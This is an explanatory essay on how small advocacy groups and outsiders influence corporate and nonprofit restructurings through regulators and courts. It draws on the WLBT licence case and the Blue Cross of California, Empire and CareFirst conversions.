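# How small legal advocacy groups influence corporate restructurings they are not party to

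## Who decides on a restructuring, and how an outsider can take part

A restructuring changes who owns or controls an organisation, through a merger, a sale, a recapitalisation, or the conversion of a nonprofit into a for-profit company. The buyer and the seller negotiate it and sign the contract. In many industries they then need a public official to approve it, or at least not block it. While the official is deciding, other people try to influence the decision. Some are competitors or large customers with money at stake. Others are consumer groups, churches, unions and small legal nonprofits that own no part of either company. In the United States, such groups have fought over the conversion of nonprofit health insurers, the sale of electric utilities, mergers between technology companies and, from 2024, the restructuring of OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that began as a nonprofit.

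A small legal advocacy group's influence on a restructuring depends first on which official decides, and then on what rights the law gives outsiders.

### Who can stop a deal

For a charity, the official is usually the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The law requires a charity to use its money and property, known as charitable assets, for its stated public purpose. A nonprofit hospital may sell its building, but it must still use the proceeds for that purpose.

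In the United States, attorneys general are responsible for enforcing this. A private trust has named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustee misbehaves. The beneficiaries of a charity may be the sick, the poor of a city, or the public at large, and as the California Supreme Court explained in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), people so indefinite cannot enforce the trust themselves. English courts let the Crown's senior lawyer act on the public's behalf, and American attorneys general inherited the job. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers that publishes widely cited summaries of US law, describes the modern version in a draft excerpted on its website, The ALI Adviser. An attorney general may investigate, subpoena documents and call witnesses, and must receive notice of any court case that touches charitable assets.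 But the attorney general may not overrule the directors on matters within their discretion, and formally can only ask a court to act. In practice, much is negotiated before anyone files a case. An attorney general who might sue can ask for changes, and a charity that wants its deal to close has reason to agree, but outsiders have no part in those talks.

Regulators in some other industries can block a deal. State insurance commissioners generally have to approve a change of control over an insurer, and most state utility commissions have to approve the sale of an electricity or gas company.

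Under antitrust law, by contrast, a large merger goes through unless the government intervenes. The companies must notify two federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ), and then wait, normally for 30 days. According to the FTC, one of the two agencies takes the case and may issue a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and a further period, usually another 30 days, has passed. At that point the agency can drop the matter, negotiate a settlement or ask a federal judge for an injunction.

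The federal antitrust agencies take no action on most mergers reported to them. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 reported transactions. The agencies issued second requests in 41 of them, about 2.1% of those where the law allowed one. They took action against 18 deals, two of which the companies did not have to report. Five of the 18 actions began as lawsuits and five as settlements; the companies abandoned four deals and restructured another four after the government raised concerns. An outside group that wants the agencies to challenge a merger is therefore seeking a step they take in fewer than 1% of reported deals.

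An opponent's task depends on what happens if officials do not act. Before a utility commission, delay hurts the companies, and the opponent only has to persuade the commission to withhold an approval. Before the antitrust agencies, the opponent has to persuade officials to challenge the restructuring with their own staff and budget. The same goes for an attorney general, unless a state statute requires the attorney general's consent, as some do for hospitals and health insurers. All of these officials can also settle for conditions, which are promises the companies make in return for an approval or a decision not to object. Conditions are what outside groups most often have a realistic chance of influencing.

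### Parties to the deal and parties to the proceeding

The companies that sign the contract are the parties to the deal, but the regulator's formal case about the deal, called the proceeding, can have different parties. An outside group can become a party to the deal only by buying something, though it can sometimes join the proceeding by intervening. An intervenor can typically demand documents from the companies, call its own witnesses, cross-examine the companies' witnesses, and appeal if it loses, but it cannot veto the sale.

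Until an antitrust agency sues or settles, it investigates largely in private, and an outsider has no proceeding to join. The companies' merger filings are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pre-Merger Review and Challenges Under the Clayton Act*, so the outsider cannot read the evidence it wants to answer.

To take part in a proceeding or lawsuit, an outsider usually needs standing, the legal right to bring or join a case. A person normally gets standing by showing a specific injury of their own or by pointing to a statute that grants it, and a sincere and well-informed concern for the public is not enough.

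### Why the public usually cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose

Charity law is especially strict about who may sue. Most state courts follow a rule that allows suits by the attorney general or another public officer, a co-trustee, or a person with a "special interest" in the trust. Gordon Rees' *Charitable Trusts, Standing and the Special Interest Doctrine*, a law firm's commentary, quotes this rule from an older American Law Institute text. Belonging to the public that the charity exists to serve does not count as a special interest.

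In a Missouri case, a trust was supposed to run a farm as a stock ranch and help pay for the higher education of children in two counties. A class of plaintiffs alleged that the trustee had never done either, and the trial judge let the suit proceed. The trustee asked for a dismissal, as did the attorney general, who represents the public in such matters and argued that the plaintiffs had no standing. The Missouri Supreme Court agreed in *State ex rel. Jeremiah W. (Jay) Nixon, Attorney General*. Connecticut judges likewise denied standing to a donor's heir, a group of alumni donors and some current students who had sued Yale University, in a decision reprinted in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a chapter of an open legal casebook.

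A California statute limits who can sue for breach of a charitable trust, and the California Supreme Court's *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) sets it out in full. The plaintiff must be the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name; an officer; a director; a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets; the attorney general; or a "relator", someone the attorney general permits to sue in the attorney general's place. An outside group with no claim on the assets can sue only as a relator, and the attorney general can refuse permission.

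The rule is sensible because it stops anyone who dislikes a museum's policy from suing the museum. But it relies on attorneys general to catch what matters, and California's attorney general conceded in *Turner* that he could not "work alone". The state had more than 110,000 registered charities, with assets of over $850 billion, when the court decided the case. Brody, a scholar of nonprofit law, wrote in the *Indiana Law Journal* that few state attorneys general have both the money and the inclination to enforce the law aggressively.

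The exceptions mostly help insiders. Debra Turner, a director of a California foundation, sued her four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. Six months later the four nominated one another for re-election but not her, and two lower courts then ruled that she had lost her standing to sue when she lost her seat. The California Supreme Court reversed, partly because the lower courts' reading would have let directors end a lawsuit by removing the director who had brought it.

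Donors occasionally get a claim heard in court as well. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early days and later sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. A federal judge let the claim go to trial in January 2026, rejecting OpenAI's argument that Musk had no standing because his money had passed through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury heard three weeks of testimony and took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, and nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Small advocacy groups have no $38 million donation on which to base a claim, so most of them have to try to persuade the attorney general.

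### How television viewers won a right to be heard

An outside group has better prospects before a regulatory agency, and the classic case concerns a broadcast licence renewal rather than a merger. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, needed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to renew its licence every three years. Complaints about the station's treatment of Black viewers went back to 1955, when it allegedly cut off a network programme featuring a lawyer for the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and put up a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". More complaints followed, but the FCC called the failures isolated and renewed the licence.

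In 1964 the Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, went beyond complaining and asked to intervene to oppose the next renewal of WLBT's license. Two Mississippi civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert Smith, and a local congregation joined the request. The petitioners had monitored a typical week of the station's broadcasts and could show in detail how little airtime it gave Black people, who made up almost 45% of the population in its main service area.

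The FCC refused to admit them. It recognised standing only for people who faced economic injury or electrical interference, in effect other broadcasters and business rivals, and it thought viewers had no more at stake than anyone else. It said it had considered their arguments anyway. It then renewed the licence without a hearing, for one year instead of three and with conditions.

The petitioners appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the FCC's decision in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966). Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, pointed out that under the FCC's test, a manufacturer that competed with a station's owner only in selling appliances had standing, while the station's audience had none. Courts had already let electricity customers and transit riders appeal other agencies' decisions about the prices they paid. The FCC also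 admitted that it could not monitor thousands of stations by itself. It offered the public other outlets, such as letters of complaint and appearances as witnesses, but Burger did not think Congress had meant public participation to depend on "the Commission's grace". Nine years of complaints had had little effect on the agency. The court also ordered a hearing, because the FCC had found only that renewing the station's licence would serve the public interest if the station changed its conduct.

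The holding is narrower than it is often taken to be. The court required the FCC to admit "one or more" of the petitioners, but let it write rules on which groups to admit and how many. The court was also interpreting the Communications Act, and other regulators work under different statutes. A group that wants to intervene in the sale of an insurer or a utility has to start from the relevant state's law and cite this case by analogy.

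A right to be heard did not guarantee a win. On remand the FCC vacated its order, admitted the petitioners, held the hearing and renewed the licence again. The petitioners used their right as parties to appeal a second time, and in June 1969, about five years after the dispute began, the D.C. Circuit threw out that renewal too in *Office of Commun. of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969).

### Briefs, complaints, comments and letters

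Few small groups can sustain a five-year case, and many decisions offer no case to join. Four cheaper tactics remain.

An amicus brief is a written argument to a court from someone who is not a party. *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae*, in the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, lets governments file one freely but requires everyone else to get either the consent of all the parties or the court's permission. The group must also disclose certain outside funding for the brief. In 2026 the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules, which drafts these rules, dropped a proposal that would have made organisations name recent members who had helped to pay for one. An amicus may supply an argument that the parties missed, but it cannot demand documents or appeal if the losing side decides not to. The committee is nonetheless working on a draft that would make the amicus brief the preferred route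 for outsiders in civil appeals from federal trial courts and keep intervention at that stage for exceptional cases. A group that wants full party rights therefore has reason to ask for them early.

Outsiders can file a complaint or petition asking a regulator to investigate or act. Complaining to the FTC takes very little effort. Under the agency's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a person can complain online, by phone or in a signed statement, but does not become a party to whatever follows. The federal energy regulator asks for much more. Its rule, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, tells complainants to try to quantify the financial harm, specify the remedy they want and attach the supporting documents they can obtain. If an agency declines to act, complainants usually have no recourse, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should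 presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. A statute that gives the agency guidelines to follow can rebut that presumption, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* notes. Customers and competitors also often complain to the antitrust agencies in the hope that the government will block a deal for them, according to *Merger Antitrust Law*, Collins's course notes at Georgetown (2026).

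Anyone can submit a comment when a regulator invites them from the public. The FTC's *Comment on a Merger* is an online form for commenting on any deal that may be before the agency, and the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that an FTC office forwards submissions to the division reviewing the transaction. Commenters may never hear what happened to their submissions. But an agency writing a general rule has to address significant comments, and the Justice Department has to answer comments on a merger settlement before a court approves it.

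A coalition letter has no legal status. Anyone can send one to anyone at any time, and the recipient can ignore it. It takes effort to recruit signatories and agree on a text. But a letter is quick, brings publicity and shows who is worried, which can matter to elected officials, including most state attorneys general.

Intervention costs far more. In 1966, when the FCC feared a flood of petitioners, the D.C. Circuit answered that the expense would limit their number, and that television viewers could not attract lawyers by offering a share of any winnings. A few states reduce the burden. California, for example, makes utilities pay the costs of some intervenors.

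| Tactic | Who may use it | Main cost | Must the decision-maker answer? | Access to evidence or appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amicus brief | Anyone with the parties' consent or the court's permission | A lawyer's time | No | Neither |
| Complaint or petition | Usually anyone | From a phone call to a documented case | Usually not | Usually neither |
| Public comment | Anyone, where the regulator invites comments | From an hour to a research project | Not in a merger investigation; yes for rules and some settlements | Usually neither |
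| Coalition letter | Anyone | Recruiting signatories | No | Neither |
| Intervention | Groups that the regulator or court admits | Lawyers and expert witnesses, for months or years | Generally yes, on material issues | Usually both |

### How to tell whether an outsider made a difference

When a regulator imposes a condition after a group writes to it, the group may claim a victory. The letter may have influenced the regulator, or the regulator's staff may have drafted the condition months earlier. Four checks help to tell which happened, and WLBT's one-year license renewal in 1965 is a good case to try them on.

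Timing is the first thing to check, because a request can only have influenced a decision that came after it. The evidence is stronger if the request also came before officials had shown which way they were leaning. The timing in the WLBT case fits fairly well. Years of complaints had ended in ordinary renewals, and the FCC limited the renewal to one year only after the church petitioned. But the FCC had begun investigating Mississippi stations in 1963, before the petition.

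Another sign of influence is a match between what the group asked for and what the regulator granted. An odd or specific term is much stronger evidence than a general one, because a group that asks an official to "protect the public" can claim credit for nearly anything. The petitioners wanted the FCC to refuse the licence, and it didn't. But as one of its conditions, the FCC required the station to hold discussions with community leaders, including civil rights figures "such as petitioners", and it probably wouldn't have written that if they had never filed.

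A regulator's stated reasons are among the most direct evidence of an outsider's influence, but they aren't conclusive. That same condition cited "the substantial questions raised by the United Church petition". However, the FCC was refusing to admit the petitioners at the time, and it had an interest in showing that it had listened to them anyway. An official's silence is also inconclusive, because an attorney general who negotiates an agreement in private has little reason to credit a letter, whether or not it helped.

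The hardest check is ruling out other explanations. Burger thought it "not unlikely" that the FCC would have renewed the licence routinely without the petitioners' efforts, but he conceded in a footnote that "strong tides of public opinion" may have had some effect as well. In merger cases, the most common alternative explanation is the size of the deal. According to FTC and DOJ figures for 2025, 4 of the 19 reported deals worth over $10 billion drew second requests, ten times the overall rate. So when a group's letter precedes an investigation of a very large merger, the timing is weak evidence that the letter caused it. Competitors' complaints, the staff's own analysis, a second regulator or a company's change of plans can each produce the result an outside group asked for. On these checks, the petition probably changed the FCC's 1965 order. Its effect on the 1966 and 1969 rulings is much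 clearer, because the petitioners brought those appeals themselves.

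## Blue Cross of California, 1991 to 1996: a dispute over what a charity was worth

Doctors and hospitals founded the Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurance plans in the 1930s as nonprofits. According to *Stinging the Blues*, an article in the magazine Governing, the plans took anyone who applied and charged everyone in an area the same premium, and in return they got tax breaks and special treatment from regulators. By the 1990s many of them behaved much like their commercial competitors, and several wanted to raise money by selling shares.

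When such a plan converted in California, the commissioner of corporations had to value its charitable assets. The commissioner's department regulated health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that cover care from a set network of doctors and hospitals.

### Why early valuations were so low

When the HMO PacifiCare converted in 1984, its official value was $360,000. Less than a year later it was worth $45 million on the stock market, 125 times as much. The Department of Corporations approved a price of $38 million for another HMO, Family Health Plan, which was worth $135 million two years later. Judith Bell listed these cases in The American Prospect in 1996. She co-directed the West Coast office of Consumers Union, the nonprofit publisher of *Consumer Reports*, so hers is an advocate's account. She blamed the low valuations on regulators' methods. She wrote that some regulators counted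 only tangible property and ignored the company's name, doctor contracts and subscriber list, and that few looked at competing bids or share prices.

A made-up example shows how the gap arises. Suppose a nonprofit insurer owns buildings and investments worth $40 million after debts, and earns $20 million a year. An appraiser who counts only what it owns values it at $40 million. A group of executives and investors pays that sum to a charitable foundation and takes over the company. A year later they sell a fifth of their shares to the public for $60 million. The new shareholders are paying for future earnings, and at the price they paid, the whole company is worth $300 million. The executives and investors now hold $60 million in cash and $240 million in shares, while the foundation has the $40 million they paid it.

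If the foundation had taken the shares instead of the cash, it would have had the $300 million whatever the appraiser thought. The drawback is that it would also have borne the loss if the shares had fallen. (The value of the OpenAI nonprofit's stake raised a similar problem three decades later.)

A high price after the sale does not prove that the appraisal was too low, because new capital, good management or a rising market can increase a company's value. Tom Gaiser, general counsel of the company that Blue Cross of California became, told Governing that charitable interests "were the beneficiaries of our good performance". That might explain much of Family Health Plan's gain, but hardly a 125-fold rise in under a year.

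The department was stricter with HealthNet, an HMO with nearly 900,000 members that announced in 1991 that it wanted to convert. HealthNet said it was worth $104 million. Consumers Union demanded more public scrutiny, the department rejected the figure, and competitors began bidding for the company. HealthNet turned down every bid, but it had to give a new foundation $300 million and 80% of the shares in the for-profit company. By 1996 Bell valued that package at $800 million to $900 million.

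### A restructuring that Blue Cross said was not a conversion

Blue Cross of California had bid for HealthNet, so its managers had seen what a conversion could cost. Blue Cross planned to move about 90% of its assets into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, sell some of WellPoint's shares to the public and keep the rest. Because the nonprofit parent would still exist, Blue Cross argued that it was not converting and did not have to endow a foundation.

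Consumers Union answered that all of Blue Cross's value was charitable. Nobody owns shares in a nonprofit, so its executives and directors have no claim on its value, which the public had helped build through tax exemptions. Bell called the public the "shareholder" of every nonprofit. On this theory, the obligation covered the company's value as a going business, and Blue Cross could not escape it by putting the business in a subsidiary.

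The department approved the plan anyway in December 1992 without requiring a contribution to charity. According to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, California law did not require one when only a subsidiary was for-profit, and critics called this a loophole.

A month later Blue Cross sold 19.6% of WellPoint for $517 million (*Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint*, Los Angeles Times, 1994). At that price, WellPoint was worth about $2.6 billion and Blue Cross's remaining stake about $2.1 billion. From then on WellPoint's value was public, and the dispute was over how much of it Blue Cross owed to charity.

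Phil Isenberg, a Democrat who chaired the State Assembly's Judiciary Committee, got the first commitment, which was for at least $5 million a year for 20 years. That was about a quarter of 1% of the stake each year, whereas foundations of the kind Consumers Union wanted have to pay out around 5%.

Then a new commissioner, Gary Mendoza, reopened the question. In August 1993 he asked Blue Cross how it planned to meet its charitable obligations, and by spring 1994 he was telling its directors that no shareholder would accept the return they proposed.

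| Date | Step | What charity would get | Approximate value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1992 | Department approves the restructuring | Nothing required | $0 |
| Before August 1993 | Isenberg's agreement | $5 million a year for 20 years | $100 million in total |
| April 1994 | Mendoza's demand | At least 40% of Blue Cross's WellPoint shares, and $100 million in donations that year | $1.1 billion |
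| May 1994 | Blue Cross's offer | 12 million shares, $25 million that year, and the earlier $100 million | $490 million |
| September 1994 | Blue Cross's second offer | All its assets, mainly 80 million shares | $2.2 billion |
| May 1996 | WellPoint's shareholders approve the final plan | All its assets, in two foundations | $3 billion |

Consumers Union and its allies sent the department letters of protest, formal petitions and a stream of legal and policy analysis. The California Medical Association, the Service Employees International Union and the California Nurses Association later joined them. The advocates also used the press. When Blue Cross made its May offer and said it did not plan to give up any more shares, Harry Snyder, Bell's co-director, told the Los Angeles Times that the company had no right to keep the money. In September, before Blue Cross had filed its next plan, Consumers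 Union called for public hearings and an independent foundation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Charity Plan* (1994).

### All the money, but whose foundation?

In its September plan, Blue Cross conceded the whole sum, and the dispute turned to who would control the new foundation. Blue Cross proposed that its own 19 directors run it, with Leonard Schaeffer as chair. Schaeffer was chairman and chief executive of Blue Cross and also sat on WellPoint's board. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Plans to Use $2 Billion for Foundation* (1994) reported that Mendoza saw a possible conflict of interest and said he had raised it with the company before. Consumers Union objected to Schaeffer by name. It also objected to the proposed 501(c)(4) tax status, which would have let the foundation contribute to election campaigns and operate under weaker conflict-of-interest rules than an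 ordinary charitable foundation.

The national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which licenses the Blue Cross name, then made things harder by announcing rules that protected a converting plan's management and tried to give the old directors a supermajority on any new foundation's board. Mendoza criticised the rules but had little success in changing them. Blue Cross was also trying to merge WellPoint with HealthNet's parent company. In August 1995 it said the department had assured it of approval. Consumers Union asked Mendoza to hold off and appoint an independent counsel to study the conversion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Merger Nears Approval*. The merger fell through, and in February 1996 WellPoint and Blue Cross announced a recapitalisation instead. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) noted that regulators had required Blue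 Cross to dedicate its entire 80% stake to charitable purposes.

The final deal was a compromise on control. The larger foundation, now called The California Endowment, became an ordinary charitable foundation with mostly new, independent directors. Former Blue Cross directors got a majority on the board of the smaller one, the California HealthCare Foundation. That foundation kept the looser tax status, but its charter banned political activity and lobbying and imposed the stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Changing those terms required the attorney general's approval.

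Accounts of the total differ a little. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996) gives $3 billion, Consumer Reports (2013) more than $3.2 billion, and Bell $3.3 billion. The California HealthCare Foundation reported that it received 80% of WellPoint's shares in 1996, sold them over several years, and passed a net $2.5 billion to The California Endowment.

### How much of this was Consumers Union's doing?

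Bell's own chronology makes a strong claim of influence hard to support. Consumers Union fought the restructuring in 1992 and lost. The reversal began with a new commissioner, whose actions, Bell wrote, gave public interest groups "the opportunity to marshal support". So, at least at first, the campaign followed the regulator's change of position.

One rival explanation is that the department had learned from its mistakes. It had seen the prices of converted HMOs soar and bidders show that HealthNet's figure was too low. But it approved the WellPoint plan after both events, so experience alone was not enough. Governing magazine gives more weight to politics. The company had insulted a key legislative leader by suggesting that he did not understand the market, and had annoyed Governor Pete Wilson by hesitating to join an insurance pool he was promoting. The magazine also says the law was on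 Mendoza's side.

The best evidence that the advocates influenced the outcome is that Blue Cross had offered all of the shares by September 1994. Consumers Union had wanted all of them, while the department had asked in April for at least 40%. But Mendoza had described his figure as a minimum for 1994, so he may well have meant to ask for the rest later.

The change also had a business reason, which probably explains much of its timing. In June 1994, between the two offers, the national association voted to admit for-profit companies as members. Until then, a full conversion would have put the Blue Cross name at risk. After the vote, a company that wanted to merge and expand had good reasons to cut its ties to a nonprofit parent, and it needed Mendoza's approval to do that.

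The case that Consumers Union influenced the foundations' rules is stronger, because the terms are so specific. The ban on politics and the stricter conflict-of-interest rules answered objections it had made to the September plan, though Mendoza shared its worry about the board. Consumers Union probably improved the foundations' terms and made it harder for anyone to settle for part of the money. There is little sign that it caused Mendoza to reopen the case, without which there would have been no terms to improve.

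### The laws that followed

In 1995 California passed a law, modelled on the Blue Cross deal, to preserve the assets of converting nonprofit HMOs. Isenberg, by then a lawyer in Sacramento, reported in *Structuring Health Insurance Markets* that health care conversions had created 81 foundations by December 1996, with $9.3 billion between them. He also cited a 1998 review of hospital conversion laws in 14 states. All 14 required notice to the state, 12 required a public hearing, and 10 required approval from a state agency or the attorney general. A compulsory hearing helps outside groups considerably because they no longer have to persuade an official to hold one.

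State legislation could also favor the plans. Georgia's 1995 law helped its Blue Cross plan argue that it owed the public nothing. Nine consumer groups challenged the insurance commissioner's approval of the conversion in court and won a settlement worth an estimated $70 million, according to Governing. In North Carolina, Blue Cross hired a former top aide to the governor as its chief lobbyist and sought a bill to let it convert without paying anything. Public health groups delayed the bill long enough to interest the attorney general and the insurance commissioner, and the law eventually passed required the plan to hand over its full value. Virginia's plan paid $175 million, which went into the state's general fund. Maryland set up a foundation to receive the money before CareFirst, the state's Blue Cross plan, tried to sell itself.

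Even a good law left the price uncertain. Colorado passed its law in advance, but its struggling plan then agreed to sell itself to Anthem, another insurer, which first offered to pay the state's new foundation $100 million. Rival bids pushed that up to $155 million. But the plan would have owed Anthem large fees for pulling out, and these eventually deterred other buyers.

### Empire Blue Cross: the full value, spent by the state

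New York's Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield lost about $800 million and half its subscribers between 1986 and 1995. When it proposed to become a for-profit company, it offered from the start to give all of its value to a new health foundation. The state's insurance superintendent approved the plan in December 1999, but the attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, maintained that state law barred the conversion unless the legislature changed the law. His reading of the statute was reasonable, and it gave politicians a chance to decide where the money would go.

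Two powerful groups, a hospital association and a health workers' union, opposed the first bill. In August 2001 Empire's board wrote to the governor and the leaders of the legislature, urging them to pass a law and settle among themselves how to divide about $1 billion. The law they passed in January 2002 sent 95% of Empire's value to a state-controlled fund for health programmes and 5% to a charity. More than $700 million was to help hospitals, nursing homes and care agencies recruit and keep workers, partly through raises. In *CU Calls On NY Attorney General & Insurance Commissioner To Block Legislature’s* (2002), Consumers Union asked Spitzer and the insurance regulator to block the deal, calling it a "staggering loss".

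In August 2002 it sued, along with four other organisations and several of Empire's subscribers. They wanted the court to stop the conversion or else send all the proceeds to a foundation with Empire's old mission. They did not try to delay the share sale that November, but they got an order keeping the proceeds in a separate account during the case.

The four other organisations, which included the city's Multiple Sclerosis Society and a group of disabled New Yorkers, were soon dismissed from the case. In *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v State of New York* (2004), the New York Appellate Division agreed with the trial judge that they had no standing, because the interests they asserted were not germane to their purposes. Consumers Union remained in the case because it bought its employees' health insurance from Empire. The trial judge dismissed all the original claims but suggested a new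 one, that the legislature had violated the state constitution's ban on granting a private corporation an "exclusive privilege". Two courts let that claim proceed.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed all the claims in June 2005. But Judge Read, writing for the majority, held that the subscribers had standing because nobody else was left to object. The attorney general had to defend the statute, which also gave Empire's directors immunity.

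Having standing did not help them, because their arguments rested on duties that the legislature had just overridden. They argued that Empire's directors had betrayed its mission, but the new law replaced the directors' ordinary duties for this transaction. They also argued that the state had taken Empire's property without compensation, but Empire had chosen to convert and could have declined. Read rejected their claim that Empire's certificate of incorporation was a contract with the public, holding that it was not a contract at all. The law applied only to Empire, but the privilege was not exclusive because the legislature could still give other insurers the same right.

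Read also doubted that Empire was the kind of charity the plaintiffs described. It had never relied on donations, and it had begun as a way for hospitals to get paid. She thought spending its value on hospital workers was consistent with that history. Smith dissented in part in *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. State*. He thought the directors might have breached their duties when they invited politicians to divide the money, and that the legislature had given no adequate reason for excusing them.

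In California, Consumers Union had argued that existing law made the whole value charitable, and a commissioner with the power to refuse approval eventually agreed. In New York, it had the much harder task of persuading judges that a new statute was unconstitutional, and the official who might have taken its side was defending the state. By the time Consumers Union lost, the conversion was expected to bring the state as much as $4 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2005), and the governor and legislators were counting on the money for health programmes and raises at hospitals and nursing homes.

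## CareFirst, from 2001: a sale refused and a long dispute over surplus funds

WellPoint, the company that Blue Cross of California had become, went on to buy Blue Cross plans in other states. In November 2001 it agreed to pay $1.3 billion in cash and shares for CareFirst, the nonprofit parent of the plans for Maryland, Washington, D.C. and Delaware. CareFirst would convert into a for-profit company before the sale, and charitable foundations in the three jurisdictions would receive the proceeds.

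Maryland's existing conversion law required the state's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, to refuse a conversion unless he found it in the public interest. A deal could meet that test only if it ensured fair value for the public's assets and kept the company's officers from profiting improperly. The companies had to prove their case, so opponents only had to leave Larsen unconvinced.

Larsen refused the sale on 5 March 2003. His agency, the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), explained the decision in a report of about 200 pages, which is detailed enough to show where most of the evidence came from.

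### Hearings without intervenors

Outside groups had few formal rights in Maryland. State law did not allow intervenors, according to Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003). Community Catalyst, a national advocacy organisation based in Boston, advised the Maryland groups and also testified, so this is a participant's account. The paper praises Larsen for holding hearings around the state, questioning the companies' executives in public, and posting transcripts and expert reports online. Hundreds of people attended the hearings and spoke.

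Larsen also had resources that no advocacy group could match. He could subpoena documents and hire consultants at WellPoint's expense. His agency reviewed more than 85,000 pages, heard over 100 hours of testimony and obtained ten expert reports.

Before CareFirst announced the deal, Schramm (2001) had studied a possible sale in *Blue Cross Conversion*, written for the Abell Foundation, a Baltimore philanthropy. He found "no economic or business reasons" for one, according to KFF Health News' *CareFirst's Plan To Convert to For-Profit Status, Sell to WellPoint*. At a hearing in March 2002, the president of the Maryland Hospital Association said CareFirst could keep its market position without converting. Bart Naylor of the Maryland Citizens' Health Initiative told Larsen that care would become less accessible and that the payments planned for CareFirst's executives were excessive. Community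 Catalyst's witness predicted higher premiums. Other outsiders wanted the sale. The head of a diabetes charity's Maryland chapter looked forward to what the new foundation could do for the uninsured.

### Why Larsen said no

| Ground | What Larsen found | Had outside groups argued it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.37 billion, WellPoint's final offer, was below fair value | Yes | The state's valuation consultant; sworn testimony from a losing bidder |
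| Executive payments | The original package and the revised bonuses both broke the law | Yes, at the March 2002 hearing | The state's pay consultant; company witnesses |
| The board's conduct | Directors ignored the nonprofit mission and ran a flawed sale | Partly: speakers said CareFirst already acted like a for-profit | Board records, depositions and the state's consultants |
| Public interest: access to care | Cause for concern, but no firm conclusion | Yes, it was their main argument | Public hearings and the state's consultants |
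| Public interest: need for the sale | CareFirst could pay for its investments without it | Yes | The state's consultants and CareFirst's own experts |

The finding on price came mostly from the state's own investigation. Blackstone, the investment firm that Larsen's agency hired, valued CareFirst at $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion. Larsen treated that range as a minimum because CareFirst had not tried very hard to get a good price. It had two bidders, WellPoint and Virginia's Blue Cross plan, Trigon. A Trigon executive testified that his company had been ready to open at $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion. Then a CareFirst executive let Trigon know it could offer less if it gave CareFirst's directors more seats on its board. CareFirst denied trading seats for money. But it never asked Trigon to raise its bid, and its chief executive, William Jews, said he had expected the regulatory process to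 push the price up.

No outside group could have compelled that testimony. ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003) credits consumer groups with persuading Larsen that the price was too low, but in his report he based that finding on Blackstone's work and the sworn evidence.

Public pressure mattered more on executive pay. By Larsen's count, the original deal promised CareFirst's executives $68 million (press figures ranged from $33 million to $119 million), and WellPoint acknowledged that it would otherwise have paid that money for the company. When the payments became public in March 2002, they caused what the report calls a "fire-storm of controversy". By early April, Maryland's legislators had approved a bill requiring WellPoint to pay entirely in cash and barring bonuses that depended on the deal closing, according to California Healthline's *Maryland Legislators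 OK 'Strict Conditions' for Carefirst/WellPoint Deal*. The companies later dropped some of the bonuses and raised the price by about $70 million. But the executives would still have received large "retention" bonuses, which Larsen ruled broke the new law. Outside groups, newspapers and politicians all contributed to the outcry, and I know of no way to separate their shares.

 

The price and the bonuses each legally required Larsen to refuse the sale. The groups' main concern was access to care, but Larsen could not determine how the sale would affect it because WellPoint withheld its pricing and underwriting data. He counted his doubts about the effect on policyholders against the deal, but wrote that they did not by themselves warrant rejecting it. He also worried about who would spend the proceeds, since Maryland's legislature had given itself control of them, and he cited New York's decision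 to use Empire's money for hospital workers' pay.

Even without the groups, Larsen would probably have refused the sale, because his own consultants had documented both decisive grounds. The groups more likely broadened his inquiry. According to his report, issues raised at the public forums informed the consultants' work plans.

WellPoint did not appeal. Maryland then passed a law that barred CareFirst from converting for five years and replaced its board, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003). In October 2003 the District of Columbia's insurance commissioner ordered CareFirst to ignore that law, arguing that the District should control its own plan. The two governments' rivalry over CareFirst later helped the company resist paying out its surplus.

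### DC Appleseed and its volunteer lawyers

The District had been reviewing the sale separately, and in August 2002 its commissioner gave full party rights to an outside group, DC Appleseed, a small legal nonprofit that works on public problems in the Washington area. There is little sign that the group influenced Larsen's decision in Maryland, but it kept working on CareFirst after the sale collapsed.

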